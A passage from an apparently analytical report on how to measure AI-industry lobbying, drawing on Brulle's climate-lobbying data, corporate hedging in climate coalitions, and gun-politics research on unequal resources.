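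The 2013 article by Berkhout and colleagues, which used data for 2005–2011, also found no general order. A null result for AI lobbying as a whole would therefore be unsurprising, and it would be little evidence about the few firms that fought particular bills. The main weakness, acknowledged in the 2011 draft, is that organizations lobby on specific legislation and not on whole policy areas. A test for AI should use bills and the firms they cover if the records allow it.

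### Climate lobbying and the chance of passage

Brulle's study of climate lobbying from 2000 to 2016 is the best model for measuring how an industry's lobbying responds to legislation. He searched about 1.9 million federal lobbying records for 12 terms, including "climate change", "cap and trade" and "fuel economy", and found 64,162 that matched. To estimate spending on climate lobbying, he multiplied each sector's total lobbying spending by the share of its reports that matched, so if a tenth of the utilities' reports in a year matched, he counted a tenth of their spending that year.

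This method is cruder than it looks, because a company that mentions climate in every report may spend very little on it. But it is much better than counting the whole budget of every organization that mentions the issue, which is how the $957 million figure for AI in 2023 was calculated.

Brulle estimated that climate lobbying cost more than $2 billion over the period, or 3.9% of all federal lobbying. Annual spending stayed below $50 million through 2006 and reached $362 million in 2009, more than 9% of all lobbying. Its share then fell to around 3%. He compared spending in each two-year Congress with the number of hearings and bills on climate change.

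| Congress | Hearings | Bills introduced | Climate lobbying (millions of 2016 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | 18 | 64 | 58.1 |
| 2003–2004 | 7 | 80 | 57.7 |
| 2005–2006 | 20 | 100 | 92.5 |
| 2007–2008 | 157 | 124 | 442.8 |
| 2009–2010 | 107 | 248 | 715.5 |
| 2011–2012 | 41 | 114 | 315.3 |
| 2013–2014 | 53 | 234 | 228.9 |
| 2015–2016 | 51 | 92 | 153.8 |

Members of Congress introduced almost as many climate bills in 2013–2014 as in 2009–2010, but there was less than a third as much lobbying. Brulle argues that this was because the later bills had no chance of passing. In 2009 Democrats controlled both chambers and the White House and had promised a climate law, and that June the House passed the Waxman-Markey bill to limit carbon emissions by seven votes. By 2013 Republicans held the House, and President Obama would probably have vetoed anything that weakened climate policy. Brulle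 told Drexel University's *Fossil Fuel Industries* that fossil fuel companies work hardest to stop legislation "when the greatest threat presents itself".

The number of hearings fell by a third between 2007–2008 and 2009–2010, while lobbying rose by 62%. If government attention alone had drawn the lobbyists, spending should have fallen too. This is only one comparison between two Congresses, but it also suggests that lobbyists were responding to the threat of a law more than to government attention in general.

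A study of AI lobbying should weight bills by their chance of passing, perhaps by counting only those that clear a committee or a chamber, because a simple count of bills introduced would poorly measure the threat that firms faced.

Brulle calls his analysis of timing "primarily anecdotal", and he had only eight Congresses to compare. He judged each bill's chances from party control when he already knew the outcome. He also did not separate opponents from supporters. Spending rose in every major sector from 2007 to 2010, including renewable energy and environmental groups, and the corporate sectors kept outspending those two by about ten to one. A steady ratio is more consistent with both sides reacting to the same bills than with one side reacting to the other.

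A company may publicly support a bill it doesn't want. Grumbach, whose work Brulle summarizes, found that some companies belonged both to a coalition that backed climate legislation and to one that opposed it. He argues that they preferred no law and joined the supporters as a hedge, in case one passed anyway. The supporting coalition's corporate members stopped lobbying for climate legislation as soon as a law was no longer a threat. An AI developer that endorses a mild bill could be hedging in the same way, and the best evidence would be whether the developer keeps lobbying for safety rules after the stricter bills have failed.

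Climate lobbying also never fell back to its 2001–2002 level. In 2015–2016 it was $153.8 million, still more than two and a half times that amount. Lobbying operations built during the fight over Waxman-Markey may have outlasted the bill, or climate policy may have become more important to business. AI lobbying that continues after a bill is defeated will have the same two possible explanations.

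### Gun groups and unequal resources

*Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, by Eulalie Laschever and David Meyer, follows both sides of American gun politics from 1945 to 2015, long enough to compare how they react. It combines news coverage, government records and opinion polls with data on the capacity of groups on each side. Both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns, but the side with more stable revenue kept growing for longer.

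The gun rights movement had financial advantages that made it much less dependent on public attention. According to the UCI School of Social Sciences (2021), Meyer and Laschever wrote that supporters of gun regulation tend to mobilize after a high-profile shooting and then lose momentum, while the gun rights movement stays active without media coverage.

Tests based on dates could easily misjudge opposing sides when one is steadily active and the other acts in bursts. Gun control groups would show clear jumps after shootings and appear to be the side that reacts, while a researcher might mistake the steadier activity of gun rights groups for baseline growth. In AI policy, large technology companies can pay for lobbying out of ordinary revenue, while many safety groups depend on gifts from a few donors. A company with 50 lobbyists on staff can assign some of them to oppose a new bill without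 hiring anyone, so its opposition may not produce a jump in any of these records. A safety group that wants to respond will often have to raise money and hire people first, which leaves dated records. Researchers could correct for some of this by measuring what each side's existing lobbyists work on as well as how many there are.
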